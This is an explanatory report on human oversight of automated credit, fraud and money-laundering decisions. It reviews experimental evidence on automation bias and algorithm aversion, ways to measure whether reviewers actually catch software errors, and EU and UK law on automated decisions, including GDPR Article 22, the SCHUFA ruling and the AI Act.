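Analysts reviewing the alerts could not have found what the system left out, but other employees noticed. One money launderer, Da Ying Sze, moved more than $470 million through TD, sometimes depositing over $1 million in cash in a day. One branch manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Internal reports also listed his network's unusually large transactions. The executive in charge of compliance did not read these reports carefully because she wrongly assumed colleagues were receiving them too.

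TD pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay the Department of Justice about $1.9 billion in penalties and forfeited money. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty. Two other regulators imposed penalties that count towards those amounts (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), so the total was about $3 billion.

### Recording, limiting and counting waivers

One of TD's gaps began as a temporary exception. Around 2011 the bank switched off several monitoring scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, planning to adjust them and switch them back on. They stayed off until late 2022. Every waiver should therefore have an end date, after which the rule applies again unless someone approves an extension.

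A waiver record should list the rule, the case, the reason, the supporting evidence, any conditions, the person who approved the waiver and the date it ends. The porter's record might show that the hospital confirmed a permanent contract, the credit manager approved a smaller loan and the waiver covers only this loan.

The record should also state how much the waiver leaves unchecked. In March 2021, almost two years before Starling traced its fault, the FCA told the bank that it was screening customers only against listed people with known UK links. Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to Britain without the authorities noticing, but it gave little reason for accepting that risk. If it had recorded that the screening left out 3,049 of 3,088 names, a manager might have questioned the decision.

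Firms need to count waivers because a single case can't show a pattern. Suppose 1,000 otherwise suitable applicants a year fail the six-month job rule, and managers waive it for 400 of them, usually because the employer has confirmed a permanent contract. If those 400 repay as well as other borrowers, the rule is too strict for people with confirmed contracts. The lender should change it to save 400 reviews and treat applicants more consistently. This result is weak evidence about the other 600, whom the managers turned down. If the 400 default much more often than other borrowers, the managers are granting too many waivers. If one branch grants 300 of the waivers, the lender should look at how that branch makes its decisions.

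Repeated exceptions can reveal faults in a model in the same way. Suppose a hospital changes its payroll company and the monitoring software starts flagging employees' salaries as payments from an unknown source. Analysts might correctly close 500 of these alerts in a month, but the alerts will keep coming until someone fixes the data or the model.

Before a bank raises a scenario's limit to reduce such alerts, it should examine a sample of transactions just below the current limit. If some of those should have led to reports, the limit is already too high. TD tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios this way between 2018 and 2022.

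## How well reviewers catch the software's errors

A reviewer improves on the software only if she notices its wrong recommendations, corrects them and leaves the right ones alone. Suppose a lender's software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An underwriter corrects 60% of the wrong ones, which removes 30 errors. She also overturns 3% of the 950 right ones, which adds an average of 28.5 errors and brings the average total to 48.5.

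Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of right recommendations that she spoils. If all errors cost the same, review reduces them only when

e × c > (1 − e) × h

c must be more than 19 times h if the software is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99 times h if it is wrong 1% of the time. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overriding software that is more accurate.

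### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to disregard software even when its advice is better than the reviewer's own judgement. Researchers can measure both failures by the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept and the share of right ones that they reject. They also need a comparison group that works without advice, because an underwriter who accepts a wrong approval might have made the same mistake alone.

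Both measures depend on knowing the right answer. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that nobody can establish the bias without knowing the unbiased outcome, and that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove it for now. Most experiments avoid this problem by using past cases with known outcomes, but a lender can't do that for applicants it refused.

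### Bankers and recruiters given biased advice

The largest experiment on bankers comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. In the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of game money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300. They then chose how much to pay back, returning 108 units on average. In the hiring task, the applicants added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes.

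The researchers trained two models for each task. The "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality, which lowered its measured accuracy in the lending task from 92% to 85%.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair model's advice and 477 had the generic model's. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those who had the generic model's advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

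The professionals made little use of either model. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model's advice, and those with a model earned no more than those without one. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

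The advice still changed which applicants the professionals chose. Those who decided alone favoured women over similar men. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with a model as without one.

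Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Yet the professionals took on some of the generic model's bias while ignoring much of its useful advice. A bank therefore can't assume that staff who often disagree with a biased model are correcting its bias. The experiment involved small sums, and participants couldn't ask an applicant for more evidence, so it may understate what an underwriter can do with a real file.

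*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that review by recruiters did make AI recommendations fairer. It scored shortlists for gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, but the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched by hand without the recommendations scored 0.813. The fairest results came from recruiters searching by hand after working through the recommended candidates. These recruiters could look for other candidates, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had to choose one of two, which may explain why the results differ. Neither result establishes how underwriters would behave on real loans.

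### Green and Chen's loan experiment

Earlier evidence comes from an online experiment in March 2019 with 732 members of the public, who on average rated themselves as close to moderately familiar with lending. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, gave each person descriptions of 40 real loans from Lending Club, an American lender, and asked for the probability that the borrower would default. They scored each answer as

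1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Someone who predicts a 20% risk scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults.

| How people made their predictions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without the model | 0.757 |
| With the model's prediction, and told the outcome after each loan | 0.779 |
| With the model's prediction | 0.802 |
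| Alone first, then again after seeing the model's prediction | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.823 |

People did better when they saw the model's prediction, and better still when they had to make their own judgement first. In that second group, the first answers, given before people saw the model's prediction for that loan, averaged 0.799, well above the score of people who never saw the model. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the model's predictions on earlier loans had trained them. But no group did as well as the model alone, so on average people made the model's predictions worse when they changed them.

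Telling people whether the loans defaulted made their risk predictions less accurate. After the first result, many people began predicting risks of 0% or 100%, because a loan either defaults or doesn't.

People couldn't tell how accurate they or the model were. More confident people did no better, and in two of the conditions they did worse. Only people who saw an explanation of the model's prediction relied on the prediction more when it was more accurate. The same explanations had the opposite effect in a parallel experiment on predicting whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial.

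The defendant data included race, unlike the loan data. When the model's estimate was higher than people's own would have been, it influenced their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. Having people make their own prediction before seeing the model's estimate reduced this difference by 81.5%.

Green and Chen (2020) warn in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which organisations adopt software to improve on human judgement and then ask the same people to correct it. They also warn, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020), that a risk score may make officials attend to risk at the expense of other aims. A loan officer might have a similar problem if her lender also wants to serve people with little credit history. These concerns rest partly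 on how members of the public behaved, and trained underwriters may behave differently.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two experiments tested whether explanations help professionals. Both used the same three fraud analysts, real payments to the same online retailer and the model the retailer already used. Each explanation listed the six details that had moved the model's score most, in red if they raised the fraud risk and green if they lowered it. Researchers generated the lists with three common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

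In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), half of the payments the analysts reviewed were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a fraud rate of 15%, the real rate among payments that the software refers to staff. Analysts could also escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, as they would at work. For some payments, the analysts saw meaningless explanations built from random details or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the payment.

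| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 s |
| Details, score and meaningless explanation | – | – | 81–83% | 9.0–9.7% | 56–62 s |

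In the 2021 experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. That improvement was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as if it were. In the 2022 experiment, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Real explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, and meaningless explanations had much the same effect.

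Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the experiments' design. Analysts who expect few frauds may misjudge a batch in which half the payments are fraudulent. The 2022 experiment also used more payments per condition, 500 instead of 200 or 300.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this work. When only 15% of payments are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which beats every result in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as costing three times the value of the payment, and a wrongly declined payment as costing 0.8 times its value. By this measure the analysts were useful, because the retailer lost 8.9% of possible revenue when they had the score, whereas approving everything would have lost about 13% if all payments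 were the same size.

The score itself made no clear difference to revenue. It led analysts to decline fewer legitimate payments, but they still caught only about half of the frauds. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model and the analysts were using the same signals. Most of the time saved probably came from a drop in escalations, from 5.9% of payments to 2.2%. The researchers counted ten minutes for each escalation, so the drop would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per payment.

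Explanations affected analysts' confidence more than their decisions. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw only the score and 36% when they also saw LIME's explanations, but their decisions were no better and they escalated about as many payments. A bank that asks its analysts whether they like an explanation tool may therefore buy one that slows them down without improving their decisions.

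Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. They also went through the conditions in order, starting with the payment details alone, so practice may explain some of the differences.

Neither experiment tested explanations written by a language model. A written case summary can include facts that a list of six details leaves out, such as a link between the seller and a known mule account, but it can also include invented facts. A bank could test the model's summaries by randomly assigning them to some cases and fluent but uninformative summaries to others. If analysts decide equally well with both, the model's summaries take time to read without improving decisions.

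### How review becomes routine approval

A reviewer may have good reasons to agree with the software without checking much. Suppose an underwriter must finish 80 files in 400 minutes, which gives her five minutes for each. If an override takes 25 minutes because she has to phone an employer and write up her reasons, it uses the time allotted to five files, so a manager who counts only completed files is rewarding her for agreeing.

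Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. If the software is wrong on one file in 200, a reviewer who checks 80 files a day sees a wrong recommendation about once every two and a half days. If nobody tells her which errors she missed, she can't distinguish a week in which she missed every error from a week in which the software made none.

A reviewer can also be blamed for only one kind of mistake. If she approves a loan against the software's advice and the borrower defaults, her name is on the decision. If she upholds a wrong refusal, probably nobody will find out. Suppose she expects ten times as much blame for a wrong override as for wrongly agreeing, and the probability that the software is wrong is q. Her expected blame is then q × 1 if she agrees and (1 − q) × 10 if she overrides. Overriding is better for her only if q is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. The lender would usually want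 her to override on much weaker evidence.

Even a reviewer with time and good incentives needs evidence the model doesn't have, and the authority to act on it. Most of the Bank of America staff who took calls about frozen benefit cards lacked that authority. If a reviewer can't change the outcome, her approval may also fail the legal test of meaningful human involvement.

Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment and found some of these conditions. The professionals wanted better guidance on when to override AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees were volunteers and discussed work with AI in general, so the interviews don't show how common these conditions are in lending or fraud teams.

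### Remedies

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the score is the way to help them catch the software's errors that has the best experimental support, from Green and Chen's work. It takes longer because the reviewer decides each case twice, so a lender could limit it to large loans or a random sample of files. The effect was modest and still needs testing on underwriters.

A firm can also insert test cases, which are files with a known answer and a deliberately wrong recommendation. They work for errors that someone can verify, such as a misread payslip or a photograph of the wrong person, but not for predicting who will repay. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 test errors, her true rate is probably between 46% and 74%, so a firm needs many tests before it can rank its staff. But too many tests would make the work unrealistic, and the two fraud experiments suggest that analysts may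 perform differently when bad cases are unusually common.

Adding a second reviewer helps or harms depending on who can override. The table below pairs the underwriter from the start of this section, who corrects 60% of errors and makes 3% of right recommendations wrong, with a colleague who has the same rates and makes mistakes independently.

| Who can override the software | Errors corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Errors left out of 1,000 cases |
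|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| Either of two reviewers | 42 | 56 | 64 |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 18 | 1 | 33 |

If either reviewer alone can override the software, the lender ends up with more errors than if it had no reviewers. Requiring both to agree on an override works better here because the software's correct recommendations far outnumber its wrong ones. If missing an error does much more harm than overturning a correct recommendation, the lender might prefer to let either reviewer override. The benefit of requiring agreement shrinks if the second reviewer sees the first one's decision, because their mistakes are then no longer independent.

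Real reviewers often disagree. In the 2021 fraud experiment, analysts who saw only the payment details agreed on 77% of a small set of shared payments. With the score, they agreed on 63%, which is no more than chance would produce given how often they approved payments. A second opinion would have exposed many doubtful cases but not shown who was right. The 2022 experiment doesn't show how well escalation works either, because the researchers assumed that the senior analyst was always right.

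The evidence for rotating staff between tasks is indirect. The face-matching studies described earlier suggest that shorter shifts on one kind of case may help, and that moving experienced staff between tasks may reduce accuracy only slightly. Rotation also lets a firm see how several people handle the same kind of case.

Requiring written reasons gives managers something to check, but a firm that requires them only for overrides makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. It could also require reasons for a random sample of agreements. Green and Chen tested a related design in which the form was pre-filled with the model's prediction and people had to change it to disagree. Their accuracy was not significantly different from when they were just shown the prediction. But nobody had to write a reason, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing one would have made people think harder.

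The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Green and Chen's result suggests the form of this feedback matters. Telling an underwriter that her last borrower defaulted may make her more likely to refuse the next one. It is probably more useful to tell her that, of the 100 borrowers she rated at a 10% risk, 14 defaulted.

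### Measuring whether review works

Many firms can easily count how often reviewers agree with the software, but this number is a poor measure of the quality of their work. Suppose two underwriters, Priya and Tom, each review the same 1,000 cases, in which the software has made 50 errors, and each overrides it 50 times. Both agree with the software in 95% of cases, even if Priya's overrides catch all 50 errors and Tom's catch none.

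| | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 0 of 950 | 50 of 950 |
| Errors after review | 0 | 100 |

Priya corrects all 50 of the software's errors, while Tom's decisions increase the total to 100. A colleague who approved all 1,000 recommendations without reading them would have an agreement rate of 100% and leave the original 50 errors in place.

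An override rate near zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors the software makes. If it makes two errors in 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer overrides it 0.2% of the time. If it makes 50, the same rate means the reviewer missed at least 48. A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are thinking independently, either. ASU News reports that in Tian Lu's loan experiment, excessive disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse, and overrides helped mainly when evaluators noticed that the algorithm had contradicted itself.

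A firm therefore has to check decisions against evidence that the reviewer did not supply. It could check each underwriter's 50 overrides and a random 100 of their 950 agreements. Priya's overrides would all prove right, and the checkers would find no errors among her agreements. Tom's overrides would all prove wrong, and the checkers would find about five errors among his agreements, with a less than 1% chance of finding none. These 150 checks per underwriter would clearly distinguish Priya from Tom, which their identical agreement rates can't do. The checkers should not know what the software or the underwriter decided.

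The firm can use these checks to estimate the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, the share of right ones they override, and the net change in errors. It should weight the errors by cost. It should also compare results between groups of customers, because a reviewer can reduce errors overall while increasing them for one group.

Review times can help identify which reviews to examine. An underwriter who approves a 20-page file in eight seconds hasn't read it, but one who spends ten minutes on a file may still be looking only for reasons to agree with the score.

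To find out how the software's score affects reviewers, a firm can hide it on a random share of cases and compare the results. If reviewers catch 70% of misread payslips without the score and 40% with it, the score is making them less careful. If they catch just as many with the score and work faster, the firm can keep showing it.

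## European and British law: when a customer can demand a person

A firm that measures its reviewers and finds that they correct few errors may let the software decide alone. In the European Union and Britain, it may still have to provide a person if a refused customer asks for one. The main EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and covers fraud flags and compliance checks as well as loans.

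### A ban with three exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a ban in principle, which a firm can break even if no customer invokes the right.

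| Exception | Example | What the firm owes the customer |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is necessary for a contract with the customer | A lender decides the hospital porter's £8,000 car loan online | At least human intervention, a chance to state his view and a way to contest the decision |
| EU or national law authorises the decision | A statute lets banks block payments automatically to prevent fraud | The safeguards in that law, which must include at least the same three |
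| The customer gives explicit consent | An applicant agrees separately to an automatic decision | At least the same three |

A lender that wants to decide the porter's application without staff would normally rely on the first exception, but lawyers dispute what "necessary" means. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said an automatic decision isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would also be effective. They accepted that a large volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. A lender with 20,000 applications a day therefore has a stronger argument for using the exception than one with 20.

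The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. A firm may base an automatic decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This can affect ordinary lending, because software that reads every line of a bank statement will pick up any union dues or payments to a clinic.

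Whether Article 22 applies to a fraud flag depends largely on how seriously the resulting action affects the customer, and the article sets no threshold in money or hours. Holding a £900 payment for an hour may not be significant enough, but freezing the account from which she pays her rent probably is.

### More than a token gesture

A firm can avoid the ban by involving a person in the decision, but the authorities' guidelines require that involvement to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision still counts as automated.

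An underwriter who signs off 80 refusals a day fails the test on both authority and evidence if she sees only the score and needs a manager's permission to change any of them. The lender has a much better case if she can read the whole file, call the applicant and approve the loan herself. Her override rate alone wouldn't settle whether she passes.

The test concerns how the reviewer works, so a reviewer can pass it while making decisions worse. Tom, the underwriter in the earlier example whose 50 overrides were all wrong, might well pass because he has real influence over the result.

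### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

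OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The Court considered three conditions.

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its introduction says a decision "may include a measure", and the Court read this broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score.
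- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software profiled people and produced the scores automatically.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The Court concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a lender "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

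The court ruled this way mainly because a narrower reading, under which only the bank made a decision, would have put the bureau outside Article 22 even though its score largely determined the result. OQ could not then have made the bureau explain the score, because that duty applies only to whoever makes the automated decision. The bank could not have explained it either, because banks generally don't know how a bureau calculates its scores.

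The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below a bank's cutoff for the bureau's score. If the bank refuses 980 of them, it clearly draws strongly on the score. If it checks their income and savings and approves 400, the argument that it draws strongly on the score is much weaker. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but not at another, and the bureau may not know how each bank uses it. A bank probably can't avoid the ruling by showing that many applicants with good scores are also refused, since the Court relied on what happened to people with bad ones.

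A bureau whose score counts as a decision needs one of the three exceptions. It usually has no contract with the applicant, so the Wiesbaden court looked for a national law that authorised the scoring. The only candidate was section 31 of Germany's data protection act, but the court doubted it was enough because it regulates how firms use scores, not how bureaus create them. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court. In February 2024 the German government proposed a new provision on scoring, but the bill lapsed when the parliament's term ended early.

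### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice addressed how much a credit bureau must explain, a question left open in OQ's case. In the new case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low in an automated assessment.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court said a firm must explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula or listing every step of the calculation doesn't satisfy this duty, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

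A useful explanation for the porter might be, "We read your monthly pay as £1,500. At £2,000, your application would have passed our affordability check." He would see at once that the lender had used the wrong payslip, which he could not learn from the formula behind his credit score.

Firms often say that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a firm that makes this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National law can't exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did.

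In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against an unnamed financial company. The company's software had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit records. When the customers asked why, the company failed to give them adequate information. The authority imposed the fine for that failure, so the case doesn't show that the automatic refusals were unlawful in themselves.

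### The Consumer Credit Directive

Borrowers lose Article 22's safeguards if an underwriter genuinely reviews the file, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. This is true even if a faulty score misled the underwriter. The new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), closes much of this gap. Its Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data", even if a person also took part.

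The borrower can ask the lender for three things:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to give his own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The lender must tell borrowers about these rights. If it refuses an application, it must tell the applicant without delay and, if the assessment was automated, explain how to get a human assessment and contest the decision. The porter could use the second right to say that he changed jobs in June and the third to have someone check his new payslip.

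He has no right to a favourable answer. Article 18(6) forbids the lender to grant credit unless the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet his obligations, so a reviewer who confirms that he can't afford the repayments must refuse him. Article 18 also sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a different employee to carry it out. The review may be of little use to him if it comes after the car has been sold or is done by the employee who made the first decision.

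The article also limits the data behind the score. Lenders may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records, and they may not rely exclusively on credit history. They must verify the information where necessary. If a lender approves a loan after a faulty assessment, it can't later cancel the agreement or worsen its terms for that reason unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. The lender therefore bears the cost of its software's wrong approvals, and it must also review contested refusals.

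The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" agreements, but not mortgages. Governments had to pass national laws to implement it by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. France, for example, adopted its measure in September 2025, to take effect on 20 November 2026.

Borrowers depend on these national laws because a directive binds governments and doesn't by itself create duties for private lenders. A borrower therefore generally can't sue a private bank under the directive, although if a country is late in passing its law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Article 22 needs no national law, so borrowers can rely on it everywhere in the EU.

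### The AI Act covers credit scores but not fraud detection

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates the software itself. It puts the strictest duties short of a ban on systems it classifies as high-risk. The list in Annex III includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. The same entry excludes systems used to detect financial fraud, although commentators sometimes describe them as high-risk.

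| System | Is it high-risk under the credit entry? |
|---|---|
| Credit score for the porter's car loan | Yes |
| Credit score for a self-employed plumber | Yes, because she is an individual |
| Credit score for a limited company | No |
| Fraud score for a card payment | No, because of the exception |
| Ranking of money-laundering alerts | No, because it doesn't assess creditworthiness |

The exception depends more on a system's purpose than on its name, so a lender that feeds a "fraud" score into its estimate of whether applicants will repay would struggle to claim the exception for that use. The exception does not affect the GDPR. If a fraud filter freezes a customer's account, the customer can still rely on Article 22.

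Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. That awareness may not help much, since in the experiments described earlier, people judged both the model's accuracy and their own poorly.

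Article 26 requires a lender that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also follow the developer's instructions, make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

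Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. A lender could comply with both by having a human on the loop, such as a credit manager who watches refusal rates and can switch the model off. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to each individual decision, so the lender would still need an exception for its automatic refusals and would have to provide a person to any refused applicant who asked for one.

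Lenders were due to comply with the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including credit scoring. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted that law on 29 June 2026.

Banks have argued that the AI Act duplicates rules they already follow on governance and risk models. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common standards for EU banks, compared the two sets of rules and reported in November 2025 that it found no significant contradictions. It considered the Act complementary to banking and payments law, though banks and supervisors might need to do some work to fit them together. The Act already removes some of the overlap by letting banks meet its monitoring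 duty through their existing governance arrangements and store the logs with records they must keep anyway. But banking supervisors mainly check whether a model measures the bank's risk correctly. A model that misreads the pay of one employer's staff can pass that check, because wrongly denying a few hundred loans barely affects the bank's losses.

### Money-laundering checks from July 2027

When software refuses a customer because of a compliance exception, a more specific rule will apply. Article 76(5) of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, lets banks and other covered firms use automated and AI-based processes on three conditions:

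- the system may use only data that the firm collected for its customer checks under the regulation
- certain decisions must be subject to "meaningful human intervention" to make sure they are accurate and appropriate
- the customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

The decisions that need a person include refusing a new customer, ending an existing relationship, refusing a one-off transaction, and increasing or reducing the checks on a customer. If sanctions software matches the porter's name with a listed person's, it can raise an alert, but it can't close his account unless a person has a meaningful part in the decision.

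Article 76(5) is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it requires human intervention whether or not the customer asks. Under the GDPR, a firm that has an exception can decide first and provide a person when the customer asks. The stricter rule suits these cases because a bank that has reported a customer is not allowed to tell him, and someone who doesn't know why he lost his account can't contest the reason effectively.

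Read literally, the clause also covers decisions to accept a customer, which app-based banks often automate. If a bank opened 600,000 accounts a year and a reviewer spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take 20,000 hours. Most of the reviews would add little, because the software would have found nothing to examine. The regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Before then, banks will need to know whether supervisors expect a person to review every clear case or accept a lighter form of control.

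### Britain allows more automatic decisions

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced that article with four new ones, Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. They turn the general ban into a general permission with safeguards.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic loan refusal based on income and credit history | Unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies | Lawful if the lender has an ordinary legal basis and provides the safeguards |
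| Automatic refusal based partly on health data | Only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest | Similar limits |
| Refusal after a meaningful human review | Outside Article 22 | Outside the new articles |
| Safeguards after an automatic decision | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision | The same three, plus information about the decision |

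A British lender therefore no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract or that the customer agreed to it. It can rely on its own legitimate interests if the customer's interests don't outweigh them. The 2025 Act also created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including preventing crime, which a firm needn't weigh against the customer's interests. But a bank can't rely on that list for a significant automatic decision, so it needs another legal basis to freeze accounts automatically.

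Under British law, a decision now counts as solely automated if no person has "meaningful" involvement in it. A firm judging this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The SCHUFA ruling came after Britain left the EU, so it doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account. A British customer who argues that a credit bureau's score is itself the decision therefore has a less certain case than a German one.

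The change of principle makes less practical difference to the porter than it suggests, because in either system he can ask for a person after an automatic refusal. But the EU's new consumer credit and money-laundering rules don't apply in Britain. The British articles give him no right to a second review if an underwriter has already reviewed his file properly.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

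The EU is considering a change to Article 22. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

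The dispute is mainly over the word "necessary". At present, a refused borrower can argue that an automatic decision was unnecessary because an underwriter could have made it. The Commission wanted to rule out that argument. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) warns in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that if necessity depends on how a firm designs its service, automation could become lawful simply because the business model relies on it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns for civil rights online. Firms reply that the current wording leaves them unsure whether they may automate at all, since a person could in theory make almost any decision.

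The German news report *Datenschutz-Reform* says the member states' first draft, early in 2026, removed the Commission's proposal and left fully automated decisions banned in principle. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this.

But part of the idea returned in the introduction to a later draft, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (22 June 2026). That text still describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but adds that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could also have made it. The introduction to an EU law guides courts but doesn't create duties by itself, so the addition would strengthen a lender's defence without changing the ban. The three safeguards would remain, and the porter could still demand a person after a refusal.

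AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that eight countries, led by Germany, asked for more time on the June draft. The Council of the European Union did not agree its position until 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) nor SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, lists Article 22 among the main changes in that position. This suggests that the Council did not endorse a wholesale rewrite of the article, but it doesn't show whether the sentence about necessity survived.

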